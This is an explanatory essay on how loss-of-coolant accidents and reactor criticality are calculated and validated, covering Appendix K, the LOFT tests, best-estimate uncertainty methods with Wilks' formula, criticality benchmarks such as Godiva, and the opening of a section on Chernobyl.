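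Appendix K to the same regulations governs the calculation. It describes an evaluation model, the complete set of codes and assumptions that a utility uses to show a regulator that its plant stays within the limits. Several of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic.

Analysts must calculate decay heat by adding 20% to the values in a 1971 draft standard of the American Nuclear Society. They must also assume that the reactor had been running indefinitely, so that its radioactive fragments had built up to their maximum. In a reactor that had been producing 1,000 megawatts, the extra 20% raises the heat just after shutdown from about 70 megawatts to 84. Physicists knew roughly how much decay heat to expect, and the extra 20% allowed for error in their estimates.

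The treatment of emergency water goes back to Semiscale. Analysts must subtract all the water that enters the vessel while escaping steam could carry it away. In a real accident some of that water would presumably stay, but nobody could calculate how much, so the AEC did not let analysts count any of it.

Appendix K also restricts how analysts model boiling. Water that touches a hot tube boils off in small bubbles, a process called nucleate boiling, which removes heat very effectively. If the tube gets too hot for the flow of water around it, a film of steam covers the surface and the metal heats up quickly. Once a calculation shows that part of a tube has dried out in this way, analysts may not let nucleate boiling return there for the rest of the blowdown, even if the calculated conditions would allow it.

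To make assumptions like these, a regulator needs to know which direction of error is dangerous, but not how big the error is. The AEC could therefore write the rule while LOFT was still unfinished. But nobody could tell how much higher the calculated temperatures were than the true ones, and utilities might have been giving up power for no benefit. Pessimistic assumptions also couldn't cover dangers that analysts had not thought of. Before the Semiscale tests, for example, analysts had not expected steam to keep the water out of the core.

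### LOFT and the predictions for test L2-3

LOFT could produce 50 megawatts of heat, over thirty times as much as Semiscale and about a sixtieth as much as a large power station. *Review of LOFT Cladding Temperature Response for L2-2 and L2-3* (Tolman and Coryell, 1980) describes a core of 1,300 fuel rods 1.7 metres long, roughly half the usual length. The designers kept the ratio of water to power close to that of a power station wherever they could, so that events would happen in the same order and take about the same time. One loop of piping, with working pumps and a steam generator, represented three undamaged loops. Another ended in two fast-opening valves. When the operators opened both, water poured out as if a main pipe had snapped and its ends had moved apart, which engineers call a double-ended break.

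*Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) describes the test that researchers ran on 12 May 1979. The reactor was producing 36.7 megawatts, and the hottest part of its fuel was giving off about as much heat per metre as fuel in a commercial reactor. Within a second of the break, steam had covered the hottest rods. The cladding temperature peaked at 914 kelvin (K), or about 1,190°F, after five seconds. By eight seconds, water had wetted the whole core again. The hot rods dried out again at about ten seconds, and the accumulator started to empty at 16 seconds. Emergency water had cooled every rod by about 55 seconds. The researchers found no sign that any fuel had broken.

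The NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, had made L2-3 a "standard problem", a test that several organisations calculate to compare their methods. The participants submitted their predictions before the test. In Reeder (1979), *Supplement to Quick Look Report for LOFT LOCE L2-3*, the NRC staff's own calculation is dated 11 May, the day before the valves opened. Only the fuel supplier Exxon Nuclear sent further information afterwards. All the calculations below are best-estimate except WREM, the NRC's evaluation model. The temperature differences are approximate.

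| Calculation | Organisation | Difference from measured peak | Resulting peak | Time of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | LOFT | – | 1,190°F | 5 s |
| TRAC-P1A with Iloeje's formula | Los Alamos | 5 K too low | 1,180°F | 5 s |
| TRAC-P1A | Los Alamos | 50 K too high | 1,280°F | 40 s |
| Company's own codes | Combustion Engineering | 95 K too high | 1,360°F | 6 s |
| RELAP4 | LOFT | 100 K too high | 1,370°F | 4.5 s |
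| RETRAN | Intermountain Technology | 120 K too high | 1,400°F | 15.5 s |
| WREM | NRC | 575 K too high | 2,220°F | 36 s |

The WREM result is about 20°F above the legal limit of 2,200°F. If LOFT had been a power station, a regulator using this model would have considered it at the edge of what the law allowed. Its cladding was about 1,000°F cooler than the model calculated. After the Semiscale results surprised it in 1970, the AEC adopted pessimistic rules in 1974. Five years later, this large-scale test showed how pessimistic they were, at least for this reactor and this break.

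The best-estimate calculations were much closer, but all except one were too high, which suggests that the analysts had missed the same source of cooling. Plain TRAC-P1A came within 50 K of the correct peak temperature but predicted the peak 35 seconds late, when the real fuel was already past its peak temperature. It would have ranked second if the predictions had been compared on peak temperature alone.

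Some of the spread came from the analysts' choices. They used different formulas for the rate at which water leaves a broken pipe, with correction factors from 0.6 to 1.0, and Reeder noted that such options could change the results significantly.

The predictions of pressure and flow, however, agreed quite well with the measurements, as did the results of an earlier test in a later version of Semiscale that the researchers had designed as LOFT's counterpart. The analysts went wrong mainly at the surface of the fuel, where they relied on correlations for heat transfer from metal to a mixture of water and steam.

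### Why the fuel cooled early

The cooling that most of the analysts missed began at the break, before any emergency water had entered. For the first few seconds, relatively cool water poured out of the broken pipe very fast. Then hotter water from the core reached the opening and flashed into steam as it left, which choked the flow. The pumps in the undamaged loop were still running, and they now delivered more water than the break could let out. The surplus flowed down the side of the vessel and up through the core, wetting the rods from bottom to top. Tolman and Coryell estimated that it moved at 1.5 to 2 metres a second and that the early cooling removed about 40% of the heat stored in the fuel.

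Appendix K does not allow an analyst to count on such a return to nucleate boiling during the blowdown, so WREM could not predict it. The best-estimate codes could include it, and the analysts already had a hint from test L2-2 in December 1978, when the core rewetted in the same way at about eight seconds. Of the calculations submitted for L2-3, only TRAC-P1A with Iloeje's formula reproduced the early rewetting, at ten seconds.

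In 1973, O. C. Iloeje and colleagues published work on how a film of steam collapses and lets water touch hot metal again. Adding their correlation to TRAC-P1A lowered the calculated peak temperature by about 55 K and moved the peak from 40 seconds to 5 seconds. The improved result is less convincing as a forecast than it looks, because Los Alamos submitted it ten days before test L2-3 but nearly five months after L2-2, and hindsight may have influenced the choice of correlation.

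### Did the thermometers cool the fuel?

The low temperatures might also have come from the way the researchers measured them. They had laser-welded 186 thermocouples (electrical thermometers) to the outside of the cladding on 76 of the rods. Each was a titanium-covered wire just over a millimetre across, attached at intervals of about an inch. The wires could act as cooling fins and delay the point at which steam covered the rods. During rewetting, they might also attract water and so measure its temperature instead of the metal's.

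Tolman and Coryell compared rods with and without these wires in several experiments. On bundles of electric heaters, the wires did not change when the rods dried out. On nuclear rods in another Idaho reactor, the Power Burst Facility, they delayed dryout by about a second, which could lower the peak temperature by 50 or 60 K. The thermocouples were accurate when only steam surrounded the rod, but in a mixture of steam and water they cooled the whole rod. When emergency water refilled the core, rods with wires cooled down five to ten seconds sooner than rods without.

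From this the two researchers estimated, as an upper bound, that a rod without thermocouples in L2-3 might have been nearly 100 K hotter than the measured temperatures, and that emergency water might have taken 25 seconds longer to cool it.

An error of that size would change the ranking of the codes. If the true peak was about 1,010 K, RELAP4 and Combustion Engineering's calculation were almost exactly right, and TRAC-P1A with Iloeje's formula was about 100 K too low, an error on the dangerous side. The comparison with the law would hardly change, because the cladding would still have been more than 800°F below the limit and WREM's prediction still about 475 K too high.

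### A harder test

The pumps had helped to cool the core in L2-3, so in test L2-5, on 16 June 1982, the researchers switched them off within a second of the break and disconnected them from the flywheels that would have kept them turning. They also delayed the emergency pumps, as if the plant had lost its outside electricity and was waiting for its diesel generators. Adams (1982), in *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-5*, calls this combination of events highly improbable. The test was meant to check that the assumptions in Appendix K would still overpredict the temperature if there was no early rewetting.

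As planned, water did not wet the core from below in the first seconds, although some came down from above and cooled the upper half of the central fuel between 12 and 23 seconds. The cladding temperature peaked at 1,077 K (about 1,480°F) after 28.5 seconds. Even without early rewetting from below, this was about 720°F under the legal limit. Emergency water had cooled the whole core by 65 seconds. No rod burst, though Adams could not rule out that some had changed shape.

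The researchers had calculated the test beforehand with a newer code, RELAP5, and Adams reported that the calculated peak temperature agreed very well with the measured one. But the calculated peak came at 6.6 seconds, about 22 seconds too early. The calculation also left out the cooling from above and showed the core refilling too slowly. L2-5 was in one respect easier to predict than L2-3, because the researchers had deliberately removed the rapid rewetting that most of the earlier codes had failed to reproduce.

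For L2-5 they had also installed new central fuel, with some thermocouples embedded in the cladding and others inside the fuel. Adams concluded that the surface wires had only a minor effect. This made a large error in L2-3 less likely but did not exclude one, because the doubt had been greatest about the sudden rewetting from below, which did not occur in L2-5.

### From LOFT to a power station

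The margins were measured in LOFT, and engineers still needed a calculation to apply them to a reactor sixty times as powerful. *Analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, from the Idaho laboratory, reports that the early rewetting probably occurs in a large power station as well. It concludes that the safety calculations for large breaks were more conservative than people had thought, but acknowledges that the laboratory's models still overpredicted fuel temperatures and needed improvement before they could predict them realistically. Utilities could not take credit for most of this margin until 1988, when the NRC began to accept best-estimate calculations with a stated uncertainty.

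LOFT left some of the questions from 1971 open. Its designers had filled the fuel rods with low-pressure gas to keep them from ballooning and bursting, which made the fuel last longer. The tests therefore could not show whether swollen rods would block the cooling water, as Oak Ridge's researchers had feared.

The margin also applied only to large breaks. About six weeks before L2-3, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had lost much of its coolant through a small opening when a valve stuck open at the top of its pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer and cut back the emergency water, and part of the core melted. In LOFT's test L3-0, which simulated a leak from the same place, the instruments showed a higher level than the true one. The researchers wrote that their models needed more work before the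 models could predict small leaks as accurately as large ones.

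## How a loss-of-coolant calculation is licensed today

Long after Three Mile Island, the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse still used separate computer models for small leaks and large breaks. In 1996 the NRC approved its realistic method for large breaks, but the company kept using the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K for small ones. In 2005 it began work on a single realistic method for both. *The Development of a Realistic LOCA Evaluation Model* (Frepoli and Ohkawa, 2011) describes the result, which Westinghouse calls Full Spectrum LOCA. The method covers breaks in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return water to the reactor vessel. These breaks range from a leak slightly too big for the plant's ordinary pumps to replace to a pipe broken completely in two. The NRC has since approved the method.

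### What the code contains

The method relies on a system code, a program that divides the vessel, pipes, pumps and steam generators into small volumes and calculates how the water and steam in each change over time. For the piping, Westinghouse's code solves six conservation equations, for the mass, momentum and energy of the water and of the steam. For the vessel it works in three dimensions, and the developers added another equation for non-condensing gases, such as the nitrogen that follows the water out of an accumulator.

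This set of equations has more unknowns than equations, so correlations supply the rest, including the heat transfer from metal to steam, the friction between steam and water, the rate of condensation and the flow through the break. Engineers call these correlations closure relations because they close the set.

The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), a manual for staff who examine such codes, uses Newton's law of cooling to show how a closure relation can limit a code. The law makes heat flow proportional to the temperature difference between a surface and the fluid. It leaves out thermal radiation, so a code that relies on it gives wrong answers for very hot surfaces even though the code still conserves energy.

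Westinghouse measured the errors in its correlations. Break flow matters in every accident because it determines how fast the pressure falls and how much water remains. The company compared its break-flow formula with tests at pressures from 13 to 2,300 pounds per square inch (psi), through openings from less than half a millimetre to half a metre across. The measured flow was on average 13% higher than the calculated flow, with a standard deviation of about 24%. The errors showed no apparent trend with pressure or opening size. This is reassuring because analysts can allow for a steady scatter in the final result, whereas an error that grew with size would be worst in the largest pipes. The tests of heat transfer to steam only reached 1,090 psi, which is below the highest pressures expected in a plant.

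### From the 1988 rule to Regulatory Guide 1.203

Since 1988 a utility has been able to use either the assumptions prescribed in Appendix K or a realistic model. According to the NRC's guide to realistic calculations, a utility that chooses a realistic model must quantify the uncertainty and show a "high probability" of staying within the legal limits.

A 1990 NRC study, Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), set out a way to do this and applied it to a large break in a pressurized water reactor. *Using Deep Learning to Explore Local Physical Similarity for Global-scale Bridging* (Bao, Dinh and colleagues, 2020) reports that one motive was doubt about whether Appendix K assumptions that are pessimistic in a small test rig are also pessimistic in a full-size plant.

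Regulatory Guide 1.203 extended the same principles to other accidents. While the NRC was drafting it, companies complained that even a minor change to an approved method might require the whole procedure, so the staff added a scaled-down version for such cases. The NRC issued the guide for developers together with the review manual for its own staff (Federal Register, 2006).

The procedure starts by defining the purpose of the calculation. This means specifying the accident, the type of plant and the quantities used to judge the result, mainly peak cladding temperature and cladding oxidation. Shockling, Frepoli and Ohkawa (2011) take these steps for a plant with three loops of piping in *System Level Phenomena Observed in the Westinghouse Full Spectrum LOCA Methodology*.

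Next, experts divide the accident into stages and rank every physical process in each stage. A process ranks high if the code must model it accurately to get the prediction right. The ranking depends on the size of the break. After a small break, the pressure can settle for several hundred seconds while the steam generators remove heat. During this time, water in the U-shaped bend before each pump blocks steam from reaching the break. The trapped steam can push the water level down into the core until the bend clears, so friction between steam and water in the bend ranks high at this stage. Frepoli and Ohkawa list 13 highly important phenomena across all break sizes, including emergency water bypassing the core.

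The ranking then determines which tests are needed. The NRC requires separate-effect tests for each important phenomenon, which also show how uncertain the model of that phenomenon is, and whole-system tests to check how the phenomena interact. Developers have to freeze the code before they assess it, because even a small change can affect results that seem unrelated. They must use the same settings for the tests as for the plant. They must also compare the code's predictions with every important measurement, since two errors can cancel out.

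Westinghouse checked its code against whole-system tests, including six from LOFT and ten from the Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF) in Japan, an electrically heated model of a power station. For one LSTF test, the code predicted too much water in the steam generators. It therefore predicted that the core would stay uncovered for longer and the fuel would get hotter than in the test, which the company accepted as an error on the safe side. Westinghouse judged the agreement with LOFT's test L2-3 reasonable, including the effect of the running pumps. But the LOFT results were about thirty years old by then, so the company already knew what its code had to reproduce.

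At the end, the developers grade the code's agreement with the data for each important phenomenon as excellent, reasonable, minimal or insufficient. A grade of "reasonable", which is generally enough, means that the code gets all the major trends right and has only minor deficiencies. If the grade is lower, the analysts have to replace the realistic treatment of that phenomenon with a pessimistic one. A realistic method can therefore still contain assumptions like those in Appendix K.

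The grades involve judgement. In *Towards Improving the Predictive Capability of Computer Simulations*, Xie, Alsafadi and Wu (2021) complain that nuclear engineers have often declared a model valid because the points on a graph looked close enough to the line. They propose replacing this with a numerical measure of agreement, which analysts could also use to weight predictions for conditions without data.

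### From a small rig to a power station

The LSTF is as tall as a real plant but has 1/48 of its volume. Its designers kept the full height because gravity drives much of the flow after a small break, and a shorter column of water would exert less pressure. But a full-height vessel with 1/48 of the cross-section is about a seventh as wide, so each litre of water touches about seven times as much wall. Heat stored in the walls and friction against them therefore affect the flow more than they would in the plant.

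The NRC therefore requires a scaling analysis. For each important phenomenon, the developers identify the dimensionless numbers that govern it, such as the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid. They then work out where the rig differs from the plant and how much those differences affect the comparison.

Bao and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with flow through a pipe. At a Reynolds number of 100 the flow is smooth, and at 10,000 it is turbulent. Measurements at those two values do not predict the flow at 2,500, even though it lies between them, because the flow there is changing from smooth to turbulent. Measurements at 10,000 and 20,000 can help predict the flow at 30,000, which is outside their range, because all three flows are turbulent. A power station is far larger than the test rigs, but the steam next to one of its fuel rods may have a pressure,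 speed and temperature that experiments have already covered. If so, the calculation extrapolates in size but not in the local physics.

This argument works only if engineers know which local conditions matter and where the flow changes from one kind to another. Bao and colleagues are sceptical of calculations that go beyond the range of the test facilities. Engineers have partly addressed the problem by testing the most size-dependent parts at full scale. The Upper Plenum Test Facility in Germany had a full-size reactor vessel, with injected steam in place of a working core, and Westinghouse checked its code against tests done there.

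### Why 59 runs are enough

After this testing, the analysts roughly know the code's errors. To find an upper bound on the cladding temperature, they attach a multiplier to each uncertain correlation. For example, a multiplier of 0.8 on a heat-transfer formula reduces its result by a fifth throughout the calculation. Westinghouse derives a probability distribution for each multiplier from the differences between the code's predictions and the test results. The company also varies the state of the plant before the accident. For each run, a computer draws all these values at random, and the code calculates the whole accident.

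The NRC accepts a result as having "high probability" if it bounds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The 95th percentile is the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. A random run has a 0.95 chance of staying below it, so n independent runs have a 0.95ⁿ chance of all doing so. The highest of the n results is too low to serve as a bound only when this happens.

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051

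0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

With 59 runs, the chance that the bound is too low is less than 5%. This number of runs comes from Wilks' formula, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks. The formula does not depend on the shape of the temperature distribution or the number of uncertain inputs, so 59 runs are enough for five inputs or for fifty.

The highest of 59 results is a rather erratic bound. It lies on average at about the 98th percentile, and sometimes well above it. Analysts who can do more runs may use the second-highest of 93 or the third-highest of 124, which tends to give up less margin for the same confidence. A utility must also meet numerical limits on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. Bounding all three together with the highest values from one set of runs requires 124 runs.

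The guarantee applies to the code's possible results, and it extends to the reactor only if the code is sound and the input distributions are right. If a phenomenon is missing from the code, it is missing from all 59 runs, and further runs will not reveal it. The analysts must also fix the number of runs beforehand, because the confidence falls below 95% if they replace an unfavorable set of 59 results with a better one.

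An analyst cannot safely discard runs that crash, because the code may have crashed due to the severity of those accidents. Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant*, give the example of 100 runs, of which four fail. Although 96 runs remain and the formula requires only 93 to use the second-highest result as the bound, the analyst has to assume, to be safe, that the four missing results would have been the highest. The highest surviving result then counts as the fifth-highest, and using the fifth-highest as the bound requires 181 runs. With only 100, the confidence falls to about 56%.

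### What analysts vary: a French example

Iooss and Marrel (2019), in *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments*, used the French system code CATHARE to calculate an LSTF test in which the break had 17% of the cold leg's cross-section. They treated 27 inputs as uncertain:

| What the inputs affect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heat transfer in the core | 5 | Temperature below which a steam film collapses |
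| Heat transfer in the steam generators | 2 | Condensation on the tubes |
| Friction between steam and walls in the core | 1 | – |
| Friction between steam and water | 9 | Pipes leading out of the vessel |
| Condensation elsewhere | 4 | Steam meeting the jet of emergency water |
| Flow through the break | 6 | Delay before hot water flashes into steam |

A fast statistical imitation of the code was built from 500 runs and checked against another 600. Over all 1,100 runs, the 95th percentile of the peak temperature was about 742°C (1,368°F), far below the legal limit of 2,200°F. This result is for the rig, not the plant it represents. The LSTF's heaters supply 10 megawatts, but 1/48 of the plant's full power would be about 71 megawatts, so the rig cannot reproduce the first moments of an accident at full power.

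About 60% of the variance in peak temperature came from one input, the friction between steam and water in the horizontal part of the hot legs, which are the pipes that carry hot water from the vessel to the steam generators. When this friction is high, outgoing steam drags water along and keeps it from draining back into the core. Raising the friction multiplier beyond about 2 made hardly any difference, apparently because water had already stopped draining back.

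The temperatures also seemed to cluster around two values, which Iooss and Marrel attributed to a threshold of this kind. Random runs over the whole range revealed the second cluster, which small variations around a central calculation could have missed. Wilks' formula remains valid for such results because it doesn't assume a bell curve. But the final bound depended heavily on the range somebody had chosen for one friction coefficient.

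### One power station, fourteen uncertainty analyses

In BEMUSE, an international exercise under the OECD's nuclear safety committee, several teams calculated the same accidents, so their results can show how much such choices matter when different people make them. The teams began with LOFT's test L2-5 and then, from 2006 to 2009, turned to a large break at Zion, a power station north of Chicago that had closed in 1998. For Zion, 13 teams from ten countries calculated the accident with their best values, and 14 groups calculated uncertainty bands.

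Reventos and colleagues report that the organisers tried to keep the calculations comparable by giving every team the same plant data and modelling recommendations, along with ready-made input files for two of the codes. The organisers also recommended 20 uncertain inputs with ranges, because no more information could be obtained from the closed plant.

All the teams predicted that the cladding would heat up, cool when some water reached it from above, and heat up again. They largely agreed on when the emergency water would start to flow. Their predictions differed more for later events, because small errors in the pressure added up, and they differed greatly on when water would have cooled the entire core. The spread was smaller for the highest temperature of the whole accident than for either the first or second peak. That is useful for licensing, since the legal limit applies to the highest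 temperature.

Some of the disagreement came from the codes. Teams using CATHARE got similar results for the final cooling of the core, as did teams using the American code RELAP5, but the two groups' results differed. The rest of the disagreement came from how people used the codes, which engineers call the user effect. At Zion, the spread depended strongly on how closely each team followed the modelling recommendations.

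The uncertainty bands are harder to compare than the central results. The teams varied between 17 and 55 inputs and made between 93 and 300 runs. A narrow band might mean that a team knew its code well, or only that it had left out some uncertainties. No measurement from Zion could show which band was right. Reventos and colleagues concluded that further work should focus on the quality of the central calculation and on how analysts specify the input uncertainties.

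### Disputed ranges and missing phenomena

Input ranges have often come from what Xie and colleagues call "expert opinion" or "user self-evaluation". They recommend working backwards from experiments to find input distributions that make the code's results consistent with the measurements. The French atomic energy commission has long done this for CATHARE with a method called CIRCE, which Damblin and Gaillard extended in *Bayesian inference and non-linear extensions of the CIRCE method* (2019).

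Interpreting the data still requires judgement. If a calculated temperature is too high, the cause may be a wrong heat-transfer coefficient or a physical process missing from the model, and the measurements cannot always show which. CIRCE assumes that most of the mismatch comes from the correlations it adjusts. Damblin and Gaillard report that an exercise called PREMIUM, which followed BEMUSE, compared several such methods on the rewetting of hot fuel. The participants reached no consensus, and a later project, SAPIUM, had to draw up common guidelines.

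The NRC addresses the user effect by giving users less freedom. A code's manual must specify the settings for each type of accident. The program must also stop if a required input is missing or outside its acceptable range, unless an independent reviewer checks the inputs. These requirements ensure that the modelling choice used for the plant is the one the developers tested, though that choice may still be poor.

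A phenomenon that nobody ranked is harder to handle. Analysts can check a low rank by varying the relevant correlation by 50%, but they can't do this for a process that is missing from the code. The main protection is whole-system tests, where a phenomenon can occur whether or not anyone has listed it. Semiscale revealed emergency water bypass in this way. But a rig can only reveal what it can reproduce, and the LSTF, for instance, has no nuclear fuel.

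### Fuel that stays in the reactor longer

Utilities now want to get more energy from each fuel rod before replacing it. Engineers measure the energy extracted as burnup, in gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium. Above a burnup of roughly 55 to 60, fuel pellets can break into fragments during a loss-of-coolant accident. The fragments may move inside the tube and, if it bursts, escape into the water. The approved version of Full Spectrum LOCA did not cover this behavior, so Westinghouse had to extend it.

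The company chose to calculate whether the cladding of high-burnup rods would burst at all, rather than where the fragments would go. Its extension uses the same kind of random runs to show, with high probability, that the cladding would not burst. Separate analyses cover small, intermediate and large breaks, and the utility must still show that it meets the ordinary legal limits.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts that advises the NRC, examined the extension in 2025. According to the ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025), a subcommittee met on 16 September and found the method sound. In December the full committee agreed that it did not need to review it. Westinghouse's code was poorly equipped to predict the movement of loose fuel, so Westinghouse used it instead to predict the temperature and bursting of a tube, which is much closer to what engineers had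 already tested. This works only for plants where the calculation shows that the tubes stay intact. If some burst, the utility still has to address the movement of loose fuel.

### A reactor cooled by helium

Much of the evidence behind Full Spectrum LOCA cannot be used for the Xe-100, a reactor that X-energy plans to supply for the Long Mott Generating Station in Texas. The Xe-100 is cooled by helium, which does not boil in the core, so correlations for boiling don't apply. Its fuel, made of coated particles inside graphite balls, is meant to hold in most of the radioactivity instead of relying on a heavy building to do so.

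In late 2025 a member of the advisory committee drafted a list of what was new about the plant, to decide where the review should concentrate. The draft gave priority to four matters:

- whether the risk analysis supporting the construction permit included all the relevant hazards;
- whether the plant had cliff edges, and enough independent layers of protection if equipment failed in a way that nobody had analysed;
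- whether the applicant could trace the release of radioactivity from the behaviour of the fuel through to emergency planning, in the first full demonstration of this kind of containment;
- whether tests during commissioning would show that the passive safety features worked without relying on an automatic shutdown.

The NRC's staff independently drew up a shorter list, which also included the qualification of materials. The first two items on the committee's list concern what the calculations may have left out. The commissioning tests can measure the actual reactor directly, but only after the company has built it. Regulators would therefore have to grant the construction permit before some of the most relevant evidence existed.

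The committee expected fewer new issues from a boiling water reactor planned for Clinch River in Tennessee, because it resembles existing plants more closely. The committee still noted features with little or no operating history, such as a tall vessel in which water circulates without pumps. For the Aurora, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, the company Oklo cited safety features that two government reactors, the EBR-II and the Fast Flux Test Facility, had demonstrated. Oklo had submitted only general design criteria, in a document that did not state the reactor's power, and the committee asked for more information about the design before deciding whether to review the criteria.

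## Neutron calculations: benchmark experiments and Chernobyl

Nuclear data carry over from one reactor design to another, unlike correlations for boiling water, which do not apply to a reactor cooled by helium. A uranium-235 nucleus reacts to a neutron of a given energy the same way in any reactor, so physicists can measure the reaction once and use the result everywhere. Neutronics therefore comes closer than thermal-hydraulics to prediction from known laws.

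### How a code calculates k

The user of a Monte Carlo code describes the shape and position of every part of an assembly, and the number of atoms of each kind in every material. The code takes the rest of its input from a nuclear data library. For each kind of nucleus and neutron energy, the library lists the cross-sections for scattering, capture and fission, and the average number of neutrons a fission releases. Physicists compile these values from measurements and fill the gaps with nuclear theory.

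To find out how far a neutron travels, the code multiplies each cross-section by the number of such nuclei in a cubic centimetre and adds up the results. The sum, Σ, is the chance of a collision per centimetre. The code then draws a random number ξ between 0 and 1 and moves the neutron a distance

d = −ln(ξ) / Σ

A fast neutron in uranium metal travels about 3 cm on average before it hits a nucleus. The code uses more random numbers to choose which nucleus the neutron hits and what happens next, with probabilities proportional to the cross-sections. It follows the neutron until a nucleus absorbs it or it escapes. Neutrons from the simulated fissions start the next generation, and the code calculates k by comparing the sizes of successive generations. The first generations start from guessed positions, so the code discards them.

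*IRDFF-II* (2019) tests a library of data for neutron measurements. In one run, the code discarded 50 generations and counted 4,000, each of 2.5 million neutrons. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of neutrons, so after ten billion it is negligible. If the program has no mistakes, any larger error in k comes from the nuclear data or from a wrong description of the assembly.

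### The Godiva sphere

To find such errors, physicists calculate k for assemblies that someone has made critical. The *International Handbook of Evaluated Criticality Safety Benchmark Experiments* collects these experiments. For each one, evaluators reconstruct the dimensions and materials, estimate how much the remaining uncertainties could change k, and specify a model for others to calculate.

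The best-known case is Godiva, a bare ball of highly enriched uranium. Physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, assembled it from nested half-shells in the early 1950s. The model is a solid sphere with a radius of 8.7404 cm and a mass of about 52 kg. It contains no water, graphite or control rods. Each fission releases about 2.6 neutrons on average, so at k = 1 about 38% of them cause another fission, and most of the rest escape.

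Hutchinson, Goda and colleagues explain in *Why Lady Godiva Should be Replaced as the Default Validation Experiment* (2022) that physicists have relied on this ball for seventy years because it is easy to model and its k depends very strongly on the data for uranium-235. They express this dependence as a sensitivity, the percentage change in k for a 1% change in one piece of data. Godiva's sensitivities to uranium-235's fission cross-section and number of neutrons per fission are among the highest of more than 1,100 benchmarks.

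They compared Godiva with two similar spheres, ORSphere and MUSiC. Experimenters at Oak Ridge built ORSphere in the 1970s, and evaluators reviewed it to modern standards in 2014. A Los Alamos team carried out MUSiC in 2021. The calculations use ENDF/B-VIII.0, the previous (2018) edition of the main American data library.

| Sphere | Measured k | Calculated k | Bias (calculated minus measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
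| Godiva | 1.00000 ± 0.00100 | 1.00000 | 0.00000 |
| ORSphere, case 1 | 1.00310 ± 0.00070 | 1.00504 | +0.00194 |
| ORSphere, case 2 | 0.99660 ± 0.00070 | 0.99888 | +0.00228 |
| MUSiC, C8 | 1.00068 (preliminary) | 0.99996 | −0.00072 |
| MUSiC, C9 | 1.00080 (preliminary) | 0.99967 | −0.00113 |

Godiva's bias is zero to five decimal places, but the measurement has an uncertainty of about 0.001, so the true bias could be that large in either direction. The ORSphere biases are about three times the stated uncertainty, which is too large to be chance. Still, the largest of these errors is about a third of the delayed neutron fraction of 0.0065, and few other quantities in engineering can be calculated this well.

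### From a bias to a limit

People who store or process enriched uranium have to keep it from becoming critical. It isn't enough for them to calculate a k just below 1, because the calculation may be too low. They therefore set a lower limit on the calculated value:

limit = 1 + bias − uncertainty − administrative margin

A negative bias lowers the limit, because it means that the code underestimates k. Cautious analysts count a positive bias as zero so that they don't rely on an error that happens to be on the safe side. The administrative margin is an extra allowance for whatever has not shown up in the benchmarks.

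If the margin is 0.05 and the analyst allows for twice Godiva's uncertainty, Godiva alone would give a limit of 1 − 0.002 − 0.05 = 0.948. With the bias from MUSiC's C9 and the same uncertainty, the limit would be about 0.947. The margin is 25 times the allowance for uncertainty, so nearly all the protection comes from a number that somebody chose by judgement. Like Hanford's spare tubes, the margin covers errors that nobody has identified.

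Analysts normally use many benchmarks for this and give most weight to those that resemble the planned system. Godiva would be a poor guide to a tank of uranium dissolved in water, because water slows the neutrons, so the result depends on different parts of the data. Whisper, a Los Alamos program, uses sensitivities to set such limits.

### Data fitted to the benchmark

Godiva's zero bias is not a successful forecast. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that people often describe the libraries as "tuned" to give exactly 1 for this sphere, and Bess, Briggs and Marshall (2013), in *What If Lady Godiva Was Wrong?*, wrote that physicists had tailored both codes and data to it. Such tailoring can hide errors that cancel out. A library with too many neutrons per fission and too small a fission cross-section could give the right k for Godiva and the wrong one for something else. Bess and his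 colleagues had reason to worry, because calculations for newer uranium-metal benchmarks were consistently too low. With the 2018 library, Hutchinson's team no longer saw a clear trend like this, perhaps because physicists had revised the uranium-235 data by then.

MUSiC is a fairer test than Godiva because the library was three years old when the experiment took place. The calculation was off by about 0.001. But MUSiC and ORSphere have nearly the same sensitivities to fission data as Godiva, so two errors that cancel in Godiva would also cancel in them. MUSiC and ORSphere are therefore better for checking the old measurement than for checking whether the data contain such errors.

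For that, physicists have to measure something other than k. They have measured the rates of individual reactions with foils and fission counters at the centre of Godiva. At Livermore, another weapons laboratory, they put a source of very fast neutrons inside a sphere of material and measured the energies of the neutrons that came out. *ENDF/B-VIII.1* (2025) reports checks of the current library against both kinds of experiment, as well as against delayed neutrons and the changes in fuel as it burns. It also reports the first validation of a library's predictions of fuel depletion and reactivity in commercial power reactors, which addressed deficiencies in the 2018 edition. The 2018 edition, which reproduced Godiva perfectly, was therefore less reliable for power reactors.

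A benchmark can be wrong too. *IER 555*, a Los Alamos report, found that the calculated k was too low for all five benchmark cases of Godiva-IV, a later and more complicated machine at the laboratory. When researchers corrected the dimensions of the model for one case, the calculated k rose by 0.00453, according to *Updated Godiva-IV Benchmark Preview*. Switching to the 2018 library added only 0.00037. Adjusting the uranium data to fit the old model would have introduced an error into the data to compensate for the wrong dimensions.

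### A reactor in which steam raised the power

Unlike these spheres, the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 contained boiling water and fuel that years of fission had changed. The main source on its physics is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7 after the advisory group that wrote it. INSAG-7 revises the group's 1986 report, which had relied on Soviet officials who put almost all the blame on the operators. It also reprints two Soviet reports from 1991, one by a commission that N. A. Shteynberg chaired for the state safety regulator, and the other by a working group that A. A. Abagyan led and that included the heads of the institutes responsible for the reactor's science and design.

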